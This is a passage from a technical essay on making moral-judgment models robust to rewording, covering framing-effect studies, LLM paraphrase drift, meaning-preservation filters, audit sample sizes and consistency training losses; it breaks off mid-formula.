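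### Stating what the wording only hints at

Defenders of invariance can reply that scenario writers can state relevant facts instead of hinting at them. If "snooped" suggests that Maya's brother had forbidden her to open the diary, the writer can state whether he had. The judge then loses less information by ignoring the verb.

Two experiments in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) support this. In the first, participants read that a basketball player either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, then guessed what percentage of shots a typical player makes. Those who read "missed" guessed 49%, and those who read "made" guessed 42%. A second group received these guesses as background, along with a neutral description giving both of the player's percentages. They rated the player 5.50 out of 10 when the guess came from someone who had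 read "made", and 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed". So the inferences alone could produce a framing effect.

The second experiment tested whether people who already know the relevant facts react less to the wording. The estimated gap between "made" and "missed" ratings was 2.27 points among participants who got every question wrong on a basketball quiz, and 0.56 among those who got every question right. For a medical treatment, where basketball knowledge doesn't help, the gap stayed at about 2.4 points regardless of quiz score.

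The effect shrank but did not disappear, and Leong and colleagues say it need not disappear, because wording can also convey the speaker's attitude. The reply also works only if somebody knows the missing facts. The writer of an invented scenario can decide whether Maya's brother had forbidden her to read the diary, but only the poster knows the missing facts in a real Reddit post, and a paraphraser that fills them in is making them up. It is therefore reasonable to treat a disputed wording as nuisance only in scenarios that already state the facts it might suggest.

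### When the answer has to change

Some rewordings require a different answer. If a model agrees that Maya should have read the diary, it should disagree with the statement that she should not have. Mathematicians call this kind of requirement equivariance. Pres and colleagues write it as $f(g(x))=g'(f(x))$, where $f$ is the model, $g$ rewords the input $x$, and $g'$ makes the matching change in the output, here from "agree" to "disagree". They write invariance, the requirement that the answer stay the same, as $f(g(x))=f(x)$.

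Elkins and Chun, in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, audited 16 models on 14 dilemmas to see whether they meet this requirement. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Models had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals: that he should rob the store, that he should not, that he should save his daughter even if it means robbing the store, or that he should not save her if it means robbing the store. Each model answered every version 30 times, for 26,880 answers in all. The two longer proposals change more than the word "not", so the first two give the cleaner comparison. These are the average rates of agreement over all 14 dilemmas, derived from the published endorsement rates:

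| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Chinese commercial models | 37% | 79% |
| 8 US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| 4 small open-weight models | 24% | 23% |

Elkins and Chun count a model as endorsing an act when it disagrees with a proposal that the act "should not" be done. By that measure, the small models' endorsement rose from 24% to 77% when the proposal contained "not", and it reached 100% on the longer negative proposal. In the robbery scenario, the US models' endorsement rose from 40% to 98%.

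But "should" and "should not" are contraries, which means they can't both be true but can both be false. Someone who thinks an act is merely permissible, neither required nor forbidden, can reject both proposals without contradiction. Many people may think Maya was free to read the diary or leave it alone. A coherent judge's two agreement rates can therefore add up to less than 100%, but not to more. On this strict reading, the Chinese models show the clearest contradiction in the table, because their rates add up to 116%, even though their endorsement changed less between the two proposals than that of the small models. The small models' total of 47% could come from a judge who finds about half of the acts merely permissible.

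The models' inconsistent answers probably reflect confusion rather than a considered view about permissibility. Human annotators read 198 of the responses and found only one that called an act permissible but not required. In nearly a third of the small models' responses, the explanation contradicted the stated answer. Reasoning also narrowed the average gap between Grok 4.1's highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four proposals, from 47 points to 20. However, the format offered only "agree" and "disagree", which gave the models little encouragement to say that an act was permissible but not required.

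The same annotations show that the headline endorsement rates are too high. Of 102 responses scored as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the act, and in 25 of those 39 the explanation opposed it. After correction, endorsement across all the models was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", so the large rise under negation largely disappears.

Training a judge to flip its answer whenever "not" appears would teach it that every act is either required or forbidden. A safer rule forbids only agreeing with both a proposal and its negation. Better still, the judge can choose between "required", "permissible" and "forbidden". Its verdict on the act should then stay the same whichever way the question is put.

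### Testing equivalence with independent judges

For the remaining cases, a developer can test whether people judge the two versions alike, as long as nobody sees both versions of a scenario. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 of their rewrites, and both found that every one preserved the core conflict. This check is useful for catching rewrites that damage the scenario, but it doesn't show that readers would reach the same verdict, because a rewrite can keep the conflict and still add a line that shifts the blame.

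The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one kind of rewording and apply it to a varied sample of scenarios, including some on which people are divided. If everyone condemns the act, almost any rewording will pass.
2. Assign people at random to the original or the reworded version, and collect their verdicts separately.
3. Fix a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points.
4. Admit the kind of rewording to the invariance set only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. A merely "non-significant" difference isn't enough, since a small study will miss large effects.

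In an invented example, 40 people judge each version of 50 scenarios, which gives 2,000 verdicts per wording. With the original wording, 30% of the verdicts are "wrong".

| Rewording | "Wrong" after rewording | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause order | 31% | +1 | −1.9 to +3.9 | Admit |
| Passive voice | 27% | −3 | −5.8 to −0.2 | Not yet |
| "Snooped" and similar words | 42% | +12 | +9.0 to +15.0 | Exclude |

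The passive stays out even though its average effect is below 5 points, because the data don't rule out a larger one. More verdicts might settle the matter. With only 400 per wording, the interval would extend more than 6 points either way and nothing could pass. (These intervals treat the verdicts as independent. If each person judges many scenarios, they should be wider.)

Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the developer should also look at each scenario separately. With 40 people per version, chance alone would move about two or three of the 50 scenarios by 20 points or more. If ten move that far, the kind of rewording is too broadly defined, and the developer should split it or drop the affected scenarios.

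The procedure measures whether people respond alike, not whether they should. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 adults a report saying that girls and boys perform equally well at math. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and half read that boys do as well as girls. They were then asked which sex is naturally more skilled. Among those who did not cite the comparison as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after the first wording and 35% after the second. Among those who did cite it, the figures were 51% and 29%.

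Holmes and colleagues trace much of the effect to a reasonable habit of inference, since speakers usually put the standard of comparison second. But the report gave no evidence that either sex has more natural skill. Independent judges would keep this rewording out of the invariance set, so a model could go on reproducing the stereotype. The result shows that changing word order is not always as harmless as it is in the diary sentence. Shared habits can also cause the opposite error. If both groups overlook a missing detail about consent, their verdicts will agree, and a harmful rewording will pass.

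When the two groups disagree, a developer can show both versions to a third group and ask whether the difference justifies different verdicts. Kahneman and Tversky favored this kind of test for framing effects and expected people to want consistency. The evidence that McKenzie and colleagues review is mixed. In two experiments from 1993, 69% and 47% of the people who had answered two versions of a problem differently said afterwards that the versions should be treated the same. In a newer experiment on ground beef, reading arguments for both sides changed few minds. Asking a third group therefore makes the decision explicit, but its members may well not agree.

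## Generating rewordings and checking what they changed

After developers decide which kinds of rewording to allow, they need to produce the rewordings. People can write them for a few hundred scenarios, but for tens of thousands, developers usually use a language model, which may change more than they asked it to.

### Ways of producing rewordings

The simplest method is an open prompt, which asks a model for paraphrases without specifying what kind. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, used such a prompt as a baseline, asking GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for up to five paraphrases of each text. When they sorted the results with automatic rules, synonym swaps and more formal versions were the most common, and very few paraphrases changed only the prepositions. These proportions are rough because the rules make many mistakes, but a judge trained on this output would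 see many examples of some kinds of rewording and almost none of others.

The alternative is to control one feature at a time. Chataigner and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each of five kinds of change. Each prompt included an example and a list of changes the model must not make, such as substituting synonyms when only the prepositions should change. Annotators checked 4,452 of the rewordings. A rewording was valid if the model had made only the requested change, the meaning was the same, and the text sounded natural. The last column below gives the share of valid rewordings among those that passed automatic filters.

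| Requested change | GPT-4o, valid | DeepSeek, valid | Valid after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82% | 65% | 89% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 62% | 67% |
| Active or passive voice | 33% | 39% | 43% |
| More formal style | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% | 83% |

The models did worst at switching sentences between active and passive voice, one of the disputed rewordings for moral scenarios. They often added synonyms, dropped content, or rearranged a sentence without changing its voice. Filtering helped a good deal with preposition changes but hardly at all with synonym changes.

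Many invalid rewordings were only clumsy, but about 10% of GPT-4o's synonym swaps and 20% of DeepSeek's changed the meaning, based on the published error rates. These figures are approximate because annotators often disagreed about synonyms. In one case, a model replaced "missed" with "avoided" in a statement that two people had "missed a lot of work", which suggests to a moral judge that they were shirking. One annotator accepted the change and another did not.

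Varying one feature at a time also shows which feature changed a verdict. Libert and colleagues' full rewrites changed many features at once, so they varied seven features of their insider-trading scenario separately.

Back-translation, an older method, translates the text into another language and back again. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń, 2025) compared it with prompted paraphrasing on short Reddit comments labeled with emotions, using ten intermediate languages for each translation system. In the table, word overlap is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Embedding similarity compares the directions of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the two texts, and is 1 when the directions are the same.

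| Method | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4, one paraphrase per request | 0.18 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4, several per request | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.24 |
| Back-translation, MarianMT | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.97 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.04 | 0.15 | 2.33 |

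Back-translations by DeepL and GPT-4 stay closer to the original than GPT-4's paraphrases, which are also about a quarter longer and so probably contain added material. But back-translation can mix up the people in a moral scenario. Three of the intermediate languages, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish, use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program translating "she feared he would hurt himself" back from one of them has to guess who feared for whom.

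The GPT-4 Turbo figures look like a fault in the process, since the output has almost nothing to do with the input. Yet training a small classifier on that output raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on the five rarest emotions from 0.17 to 0.31. Training on GPT-4's good translations or on extra copies of the original comments produced the same increase. A gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the rewordings were faithful.

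People also make mistakes when they paraphrase. *AutoQA* (Xu, Semnani and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier project in which 17% of the paraphrases people wrote changed the meaning. The standard was strict because these were questions to a database, where "near me" and "near my home" count as different.

### Variety without drift

Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off in automatic paraphrasing, where more varied output contains more errors. They therefore generated varied paraphrases and filtered them strictly. They also paraphrased some sentences three times, each time starting from the previous paraphrase, and warn that further rounds amplify earlier mistakes. For moral scenarios, it is safer to start every rewording from the original. If each round has a 5% chance of losing the motive, about 14% of texts will have lost it after three rounds.

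Five versions per scenario is a common maximum. Chataigner and colleagues asked for up to five in order of preference and kept the first that passed their filters, or the original sentence if none did. DeepSeek usually returned more candidates than GPT-4o and made larger edits, but a smaller share of its preposition and synonym candidates were valid. Asking for several versions at once instead of one at a time made little difference in Radliński and colleagues' tests. Requesting different kinds of change from the approved list is a better way to get variety than requesting more versions in one prompt.

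The prompt should also list the facts that the rewording must keep. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes such a prompt for rewriting moral dilemmas. It forbids removing the given characteristics of the people involved and puts text that the model may not change between markers. But it also tells the model to list only five entries and add an ellipsis if there are more, which can remove potential victims from a dilemma about whom to save. The prompt itself can therefore introduce a distortion, even when the model follows it exactly.

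For the diary sentence, a prompt might read:

> Rewrite the scenario by changing the order of its clauses. Change nothing else.
>
> State each of these facts as directly as the original does:
> 1. Maya is the person who acted.
> 2. She read a diary.
> 3. The diary belonged to her brother.
> 4. She read it because she feared he would hurt himself.
>
> The scenario does not mention whether her brother gave permission, whether he was really in danger, how she got the diary or how she felt afterwards. Do not add or hint at any of this.
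>
> Do not add or remove words that express praise or blame.
>
> If you cannot do this, return only the word NONE.
>
> Scenario: Maya read her brother's diary because she feared he would hurt himself.

The list of details the scenario leaves unstated matters as much as the list of facts, because models tend to fill gaps when writing fluent prose. Returning NONE is better than returning the original unchanged, which Chataigner and colleagues' prompts allow, because unchanged copies inflate the count of successful rewordings. For a large dataset, a language model will have to draw up the lists too, and any fact it misses will not be protected from change. People should check a sample of the lists before using them to generate rewordings.

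### What paraphrasers change unasked

Even a careful prompt has to counteract a model's strong rewriting habits. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026), by one of the two researchers behind the Reddit study, measured these habits in recent models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 first-person narratives, averaging 244 words, under three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third simply to rewrite it.

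Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style. Under the "improve" prompt, each feature moved in the same direction in all three models. First-person pronouns fell by 8.6% and contractions by 31%, while words associated with emotion rose by 14%. The bare instruction to rewrite moved every feature in the same direction as the "improve" prompt, with a slightly stronger effect overall, so the word "improve" did not cause the changes.

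Five more measures concerned how narrators relate to what happened. Causal words and phrases such as "because" and "as a result" became rarer, as did clauses about acting or perceiving. Abstract nouns such as "situation" and phrases such as "looking back" became more common. Each change was between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations, which is small to medium by the usual convention.

Asking the models to preserve the original voice cut the average size of the 13 style changes by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations. The overall direction of the changes stayed the same, although contractions and sentence length reversed for GPT-5.4 and Claude. The instruction had little effect on the features that would matter most for moral scenarios. It reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15%, and causal wording still declined.

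In one story, the narrator messages a stranger who seems upset, and explains that they love to keep everyone around them happy. Claude, told to preserve the voice, reworded this as a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing okay, which is arguably a different motive.

Models also go beyond their instructions when asked for small changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays from 2021 about self-driving cars with revisions by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. When told to make minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%. The students rarely changed any part of speech by more than 5%. In general revisions, the models increased positive language by 37 to 54% and negative language by 24 to 38%. The models mostly moved the essays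 in the same direction, while the students' revisions varied widely.

One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the premise, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The models usually received an expert's advice on improving the essay, which may have prompted some of the other changes, but the students had received the same advice.

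The third study is older but the most closely related to morals. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested 12 rewriting prompts on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro. The texts came from people who had also completed questionnaires about their personality, empathy and moral values, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts. After rewriting, the classifiers predicted strong moral concerns more often and empathy less often. The classifiers were weak even on the originals. For moral values, their F1 score was 0.64 on the originals and 0.58 on the rewrites, compared with 0.52 for guessing, so rewriting removed about half of their advantage over guessing.

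Some evidence suggests that language models can edit short moral texts without changing much of their meaning. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested 11 models on repairing moral sentences with deliberately damaged grammar, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared each repair with the original. For every model, at least 91% of repairs kept the same actors, and at least 91% kept the same actions. When the meaning changed, it was mostly because the model had added morally irrelevant detail. But repairing grammar is a narrower task than rewording, and the comparison had no separate question about motive.

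### Why a shared direction matters

Random errors in rewordings partly cancel out, but errors that all point the same way do not. Suppose that rewording $j$ shifts the judge's score by $b+e_j$, where $b$ is a shift common to all rewordings and $e_j$ varies at random around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average shift over $m$ rewordings is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(b+e_j)=b+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e_j$$

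The last term is typically about $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ in size, so it shrinks as $m$ grows, while $b$ does not change. If $b$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, the average is 0.1 give or take 0.3 with one rewording, and 0.1 give or take 0.03 with a hundred. More rewordings therefore tie the judge's verdict more closely to the shifted version of the scenario.

Mixing models from different companies doesn't solve this if they share $b$. Van Nuenen's three models shared its direction, though GPT-5.4's changes were less than half as large as Gemini's. More randomness doesn't solve it either. Van Nuenen repeated the rewriting at three temperatures and found nearly the same pattern of changes each time. A better remedy is to request changes that push the other way, such as more contractions, or an explicit "because" wherever the original states a reason. A developer can then count these features in the originals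 and the rewordings and adjust the mix until the counts match.

These three studies measured style, emotional language and the narrator's stance, not moral verdicts, and van Nuenen did not check whether human readers notice the changes. It is reasonable to infer that the same drift would alter a moral judge's verdicts, because readers learn who acted and why from first-person and causal wording, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a post from another point of view changed about a quarter of verdicts. But those retellings changed much more than 9% of the pronouns. Judging the 2,700 rewrites alongside their originals would settle the matter only if the stories called for a verdict, and many do not.

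### What each filter catches

The usual safeguard is to generate more rewordings than needed and discard the bad ones. Diary versions (c), (d) and (e) are useful test cases because (c) omits who read the diary, (d) says "snooped", and (e) omits the motive.

Word overlap is the cheapest filter. Counting "brother's" and "brother" as the same word, the overlap with the original sentence is as follows:

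| Version | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| (a) clauses swapped | 0.85 |
| (b) "private diary, worried about his safety" | 0.21 |
| (c) no actor | 0.53 |
| (d) "snooped" | 0.79 |
| (e) no motive | 0.42 |
| "feared" replaced by "hoped" | 0.85 |

A cutoff of 0.6 would remove (c) and (e), but it would accept (d) and a version in which Maya hopes that her brother will hurt himself. That version scores exactly as high as the harmless swap of clauses. Word overlap is useful for little beyond spotting copies and large deletions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an experiment that uses this weakness, with moral scenarios that keep most of their original words but change their meaning.

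Embedding similarity also depends heavily on wording, although it is meant to recognize the same meaning in different words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a filter in a working software system that was supposed to flag a rewritten instruction if its similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The filter did worst on weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and changed quantities, both of which can decide a moral case.

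Frias's explanation is that people reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by replacing nearly all the words. In the test texts, typical reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while full faithful restatements had only 0.06. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the best two embedding models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90% of the time. The embeddings therefore hold some information about which is which, but no single similarity cutoff separates the two. At five cutoffs that are used in practice, nine configurations scored between 45 and 70% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The test sets were small, were labeled by one annotator, and contained instructions rather than stories.

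Van Nuenen's study of narratives has the same problem. Random pairs of texts had an average similarity of 0.22, whereas a rewrite and its original averaged 0.90 when GPT-5.4 did the rewriting, 0.85 with Claude and 0.84 with Gemini. Van Nuenen takes this as confirmation that the rewriting changed form more than content. The scores do show that the rewrites were about the same events, but motive or agency may still have been lost, since the rewrites had fewer causal words and fewer first-person pronouns. A ten-word clause that gives the motive is only about 4% of a 244-word story, so losing it may barely change the score. Frias's 56 broken instructions all scored between 0.83 and 1.00. Frias used a different embedding model, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but scores of 0.84 to 0.90 do not guarantee that the meaning was preserved. The same caution applies to Sourati and colleagues'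 finding that 87% of their rewrites scored above 0.95.

An entailment filter checks whether one text follows from another, and it has to check in both directions. Version (e) follows from the original, since anyone who read the diary out of fear read the diary, so a one-way check can accept it. But the original does not follow from (e), which gives no reason for reading the diary. A two-way check should also reject (c), because nothing in it implies that Maya was the reader. Version (d) is harder to catch because "snooped" describes the same act with added disapproval, and a model trained to compare facts may well accept it.

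The entailment model that Frias tried ranked faithful rewrites above broken ones 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% of the time on 40 texts written in a separate session. Because the second set is small, its true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 71%. Entailment models are also classifiers, so they can rely on shortcuts of their own.

Comparing extracted facts is a stricter check. Xu and colleagues used an early version of it for database questions, translating each paraphrase into a formal query and keeping it only if the query was identical to the original's. Because there are so many possible queries, a wrong paraphrase would rarely produce the right one by chance. The method also discards some good paraphrases, a loss they considered acceptable.

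A moral scenario has no complete formal translation, but a language model can fill in a form that records its main details: who acted, what they did, to whom, why, with whose permission, and what they knew. The model should fill in the form for the rewording without seeing the original, because otherwise it may copy a missing name from the original. The form for version (c) then has no actor and the form for (e) has no motive, so the filter rejects both. Version (d) passes unless the form has a line for words that praise or blame. The filter catches only changes to details the form covers, so it would accept (e) if the form had lines only for actors and actions.

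Human auditors can catch all three, but only if they are asked the right questions. Four members of Sourati and colleagues' own team rated 20 pairs of texts for similarity, and the average was 2.97 out of 3. The top rating allowed "minor differences", so a rater could easily give it to a rewording that left out a motive. It is better to ask whether each listed fact is still there, whether the rewording added anything, and whether it makes anyone look better or worse.

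| Filter | (c) no actor | (d) "snooped" | (e) no motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, cutoff 0.6 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Embedding similarity | Probably accepts | Probably accepts | Uncertain |
| Two-way entailment | Should reject | May accept | Should reject |
| Extracted facts | Rejects | Accepts unless the form covers tone | Rejects |
| Human audit with specific questions | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

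The word-overlap row comes from the scores above, and the other rows show what each method should do if it works as intended. Word overlap happens to do well on (c) and (e) in these examples, but the same cutoff would reject any faithful rewording that uses different words.

Filters can also skew the data by rejecting some kinds of text more than others. Chataigner and colleagues measured naturalness by how predictable a text was to an older language model. This check hurt accuracy most for African American English, possibly because the model was biased against the dialect. A moral judgment model trained on the texts that passed would see less of the dialect than the developer intended.

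Before relying on any filter, a developer should test it on rewordings that are known to be wrong. *Sentence Smith* (2025) describes a system that makes them automatically. It converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one element (by adding a negation, for example), and writes a new sentence from the altered graph, keeping the wording as close as possible to the original. An entailment model then confirms that the meaning changed. The graphs leave out some information about tense and scope, so people would have to write some of the test cases, along with those about motive and tone in which the moral difference is subtle.

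### How many rewordings to audit

Nobody can read 50,000 rewordings, but a random sample can put a ceiling on how many are distorted. If a share $p$ of all rewordings is distorted, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in 100 therefore means that the true rate is probably below 3%. At a rate of 3%, 50,000 rewordings would put 1,500 distorted texts into the training data. Even if none of Sourati and colleagues' 20 pairs had been distorted, the upper bound would have been 14%.

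Van Nuenen and Sachdeva audited 100 altered Reddit posts. None had lost its core conflict, so the rate of such failures is probably below 3%. Six posts failed at least one check, for reasons such as a shift in tone or a detail out of context. The upper bound on the rate of these problems is about 11.5%.

Each failure found means that the sample must be larger to support the same claim. The table gives the number of rewordings to audit.

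| To show that the distortion rate is below | With no failures | With 1 failure | With 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 | 208 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The developer should set the sample size and the number of failures to tolerate before starting, because adding items until the result looks good gives a bound that is too low.

The sample has to come from the rewordings that passed filtering, because the judge will train on those. Each kind of change needs its own sample, since a low error rate for changes in clause order doesn't imply a low rate for changes to the passive. Drawing only one rewording per scenario is also better. Five rewordings of the same scenario may share a mistake, so 100 rewordings of 20 scenarios provide less information than 100 rewordings of 100 scenarios.

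The calculation assumes that auditors notice every distortion. The developer can test this by mixing in rewordings known to be distorted and counting how many the auditors catch. If they catch only 80%, a bound of 3% becomes 3.7%. A new paraphraser or source of scenarios needs a new audit, since the repairs Frias tuned on one set of texts did little better than chance on another.

Checking rewordings one at a time will still miss a slight drift that affects all of them. No reviewer would reject a rewording for having one fewer "I" than the original. The drift shows up only in totals, so the developer also has to compare how often first-person pronouns, causal words and emotional language appear in the full sets of originals and rewordings.

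## Choosing the training objective

Once the rewordings have passed their checks, a developer has to choose a loss, a number that measures how far the judge's outputs are from what the developer wants. Training changes the judge's weights in small steps that lower the loss, so the judge can learn different things from the same rewordings depending on which loss the developer chooses.

Suppose the judge gives "wrong" a probability of 0.30 for the original diary scenario, which annotators labeled "acceptable", and 0.55 for version (b), "Maya went through her brother's private diary, worried about his safety." If the judge outputs the more probable verdict, its verdict changes from "acceptable" for the original to "wrong" for (b).

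### Copying the label

Paraphrase augmentation uses the ordinary classification loss, cross-entropy, on every version:

$$L_{\text{copy}}=-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(y\mid \tilde x_j)$$

$x$ is the original scenario, $y$ is its label, $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_m$ are the rewordings, $\theta$ stands for the judge's weights, and $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the judge gives to verdict $y$ after reading $x$. Using natural logarithms, the original contributes $-\log 0.70=0.357$ and version (b) contributes $-\log 0.45=0.799$.

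Both terms shrink as "acceptable" becomes more probable, so training moves both outputs toward "acceptable". The formula doesn't compare the outputs, so they become alike only because they have the same target. Using this loss means assuming that annotators would give each rewording the same label as the original, and copied labels count as much as labels a person assigned.

### Penalizing the difference

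Consistency regularization applies the label to the original only and adds a penalty:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}D\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde x_j)\big)$$

$P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the set of probabilities the judge assigns to the possible verdicts on text $x$, $D$ measures the difference between two such sets and is zero when they match, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Using this penalty means assuming that the judge should be equally confident about both texts.

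The simplest $D$ is the squared difference, $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities the model assigns to "wrong" for the original and the rewording. In the diary example, it is $0.25^2=0.0625$.

A common alternative is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) applies to a text and its altered version:

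$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

$P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the two probabilities of verdict $k$. The divergence from the original to version (b) is $0.30\log(0.30/0.55)+0.70\log(0.70/0.45)\approx 0.127$. In the other direction it is about 0.135, so the order matters a little.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence removes the dependence on order by comparing each distribution with their average, $M$:

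$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The average probability of "wrong" is 0.425, and the divergence is about 0.032. The formula extends to any number of versions. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, applies it to an original image and two altered copies by averaging three KL terms.

The direction in which each loss moves each output matters, but the sizes of these numbers mean little by themselves because $\lambda$ can rescale them. The table shows the push on the log-odds of "wrong", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which the network computes before converting it to a probability. A minus sign means a push toward "acceptable".

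| Objective | Value | Push on original | Push on version (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied labels | 1.155 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Squared difference | 0.0625 | +0.105 | −0.124 |
| KL, both outputs free | 0.127 | +0.220 | −0.250 |
| KL, original held fixed | 0.127 | 0 | −0.250 |
| JS | 0.032 | +0.057 | −0.062 |

Copied labels move both outputs toward the human verdict. The penalties, unless one side is fixed, move the outputs toward each other, which pushes the original *away* from its correct label. (The table treats each output as if it could move alone. In a real network they share weights, so training on one text also moves the other.)

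The penalties differ most when the judge confidently reverses its verdict. If the judge gives "wrong" a probability of 0.01 for the original and 0.99 for the rewording, KL with the original fixed pushes the rewording's log-odds down with a gradient of 0.98, compared with 0.019 for the squared difference and 0.023 for JS. A confident reversal could be a bad error by the judge, or the paraphraser could have changed a fact. KL therefore suits a developer who trusts the rewordings, while the squared difference and JS do less damage when some rewordings are faulty.

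Experiments offer only loose guidance on which penalty to choose. *Squared $\ell_2$ Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the ideal penalty depends on one's assumptions, but recommended squared distance as a general choice. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang and Wu, 2022) also favored squared distance after tests on synthetic data. The 2020 paper penalized distances between internal representations instead of probabilities, so the problem of squared distance correcting confident reversals only weakly may not apply there. It also found that models trained without any penalty learned invariance poorly even when they were just as accurate.

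### Where the penalty came from

The consistency penalty was originally a way to train with fewer labels. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, and the penalty can use the unlabeled ones because computing it doesn't require labels. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to 2014.

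Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, applied consistency training to text classification. Earlier methods mostly added simple noise to the input, but they used back-translation to produce varied paraphrases. Their objective added the consistency penalty on unlabeled texts to ordinary cross-entropy on labeled ones, usually with $\lambda=1$. Trained on 20 labeled film reviews plus unlabeled ones, their classifier had an error rate of 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model trained on 25,000 labeled reviews. This success may not carry over to moral judgment, because a loose paraphrase usually preserves whether a review is favorable, but changing one clause of a scenario can change the moral verdict.

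### Scores and preferences

A reward model returns a score instead of probabilities. Wu and colleagues start from data in which each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a human score $s$, and they minimize the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of the response, and $\alpha$ plays the part of $\lambda$. Their default is $\alpha=10$. The copied-label alternative replaces the second term with $(r(x,\tilde y)-s)^2$.

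Suppose the human score is 3.0 and the model gives 3.2 to the original and 2.4 to the paraphrase. Training with copied labels lowers the original's score and raises the paraphrase's until both reach 3.0. The penalty also raises the paraphrase's score, but it lowers the original's so strongly that it may at first fall below 3.0, and only the first term can bring it back. Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the responses, because paraphrasing prompts did worse in preliminary tests. This may be an obstacle for moral judgment models, since the scenario would often be in the prompt.

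Many reward models learn from pairs instead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the margin between their scores:

$$\Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l),\qquad L_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Adding 3 points to both scores changes nothing, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. A matching consistency objective compares margins:

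$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta)+\lambda(\Delta-\tilde\Delta)^2$$

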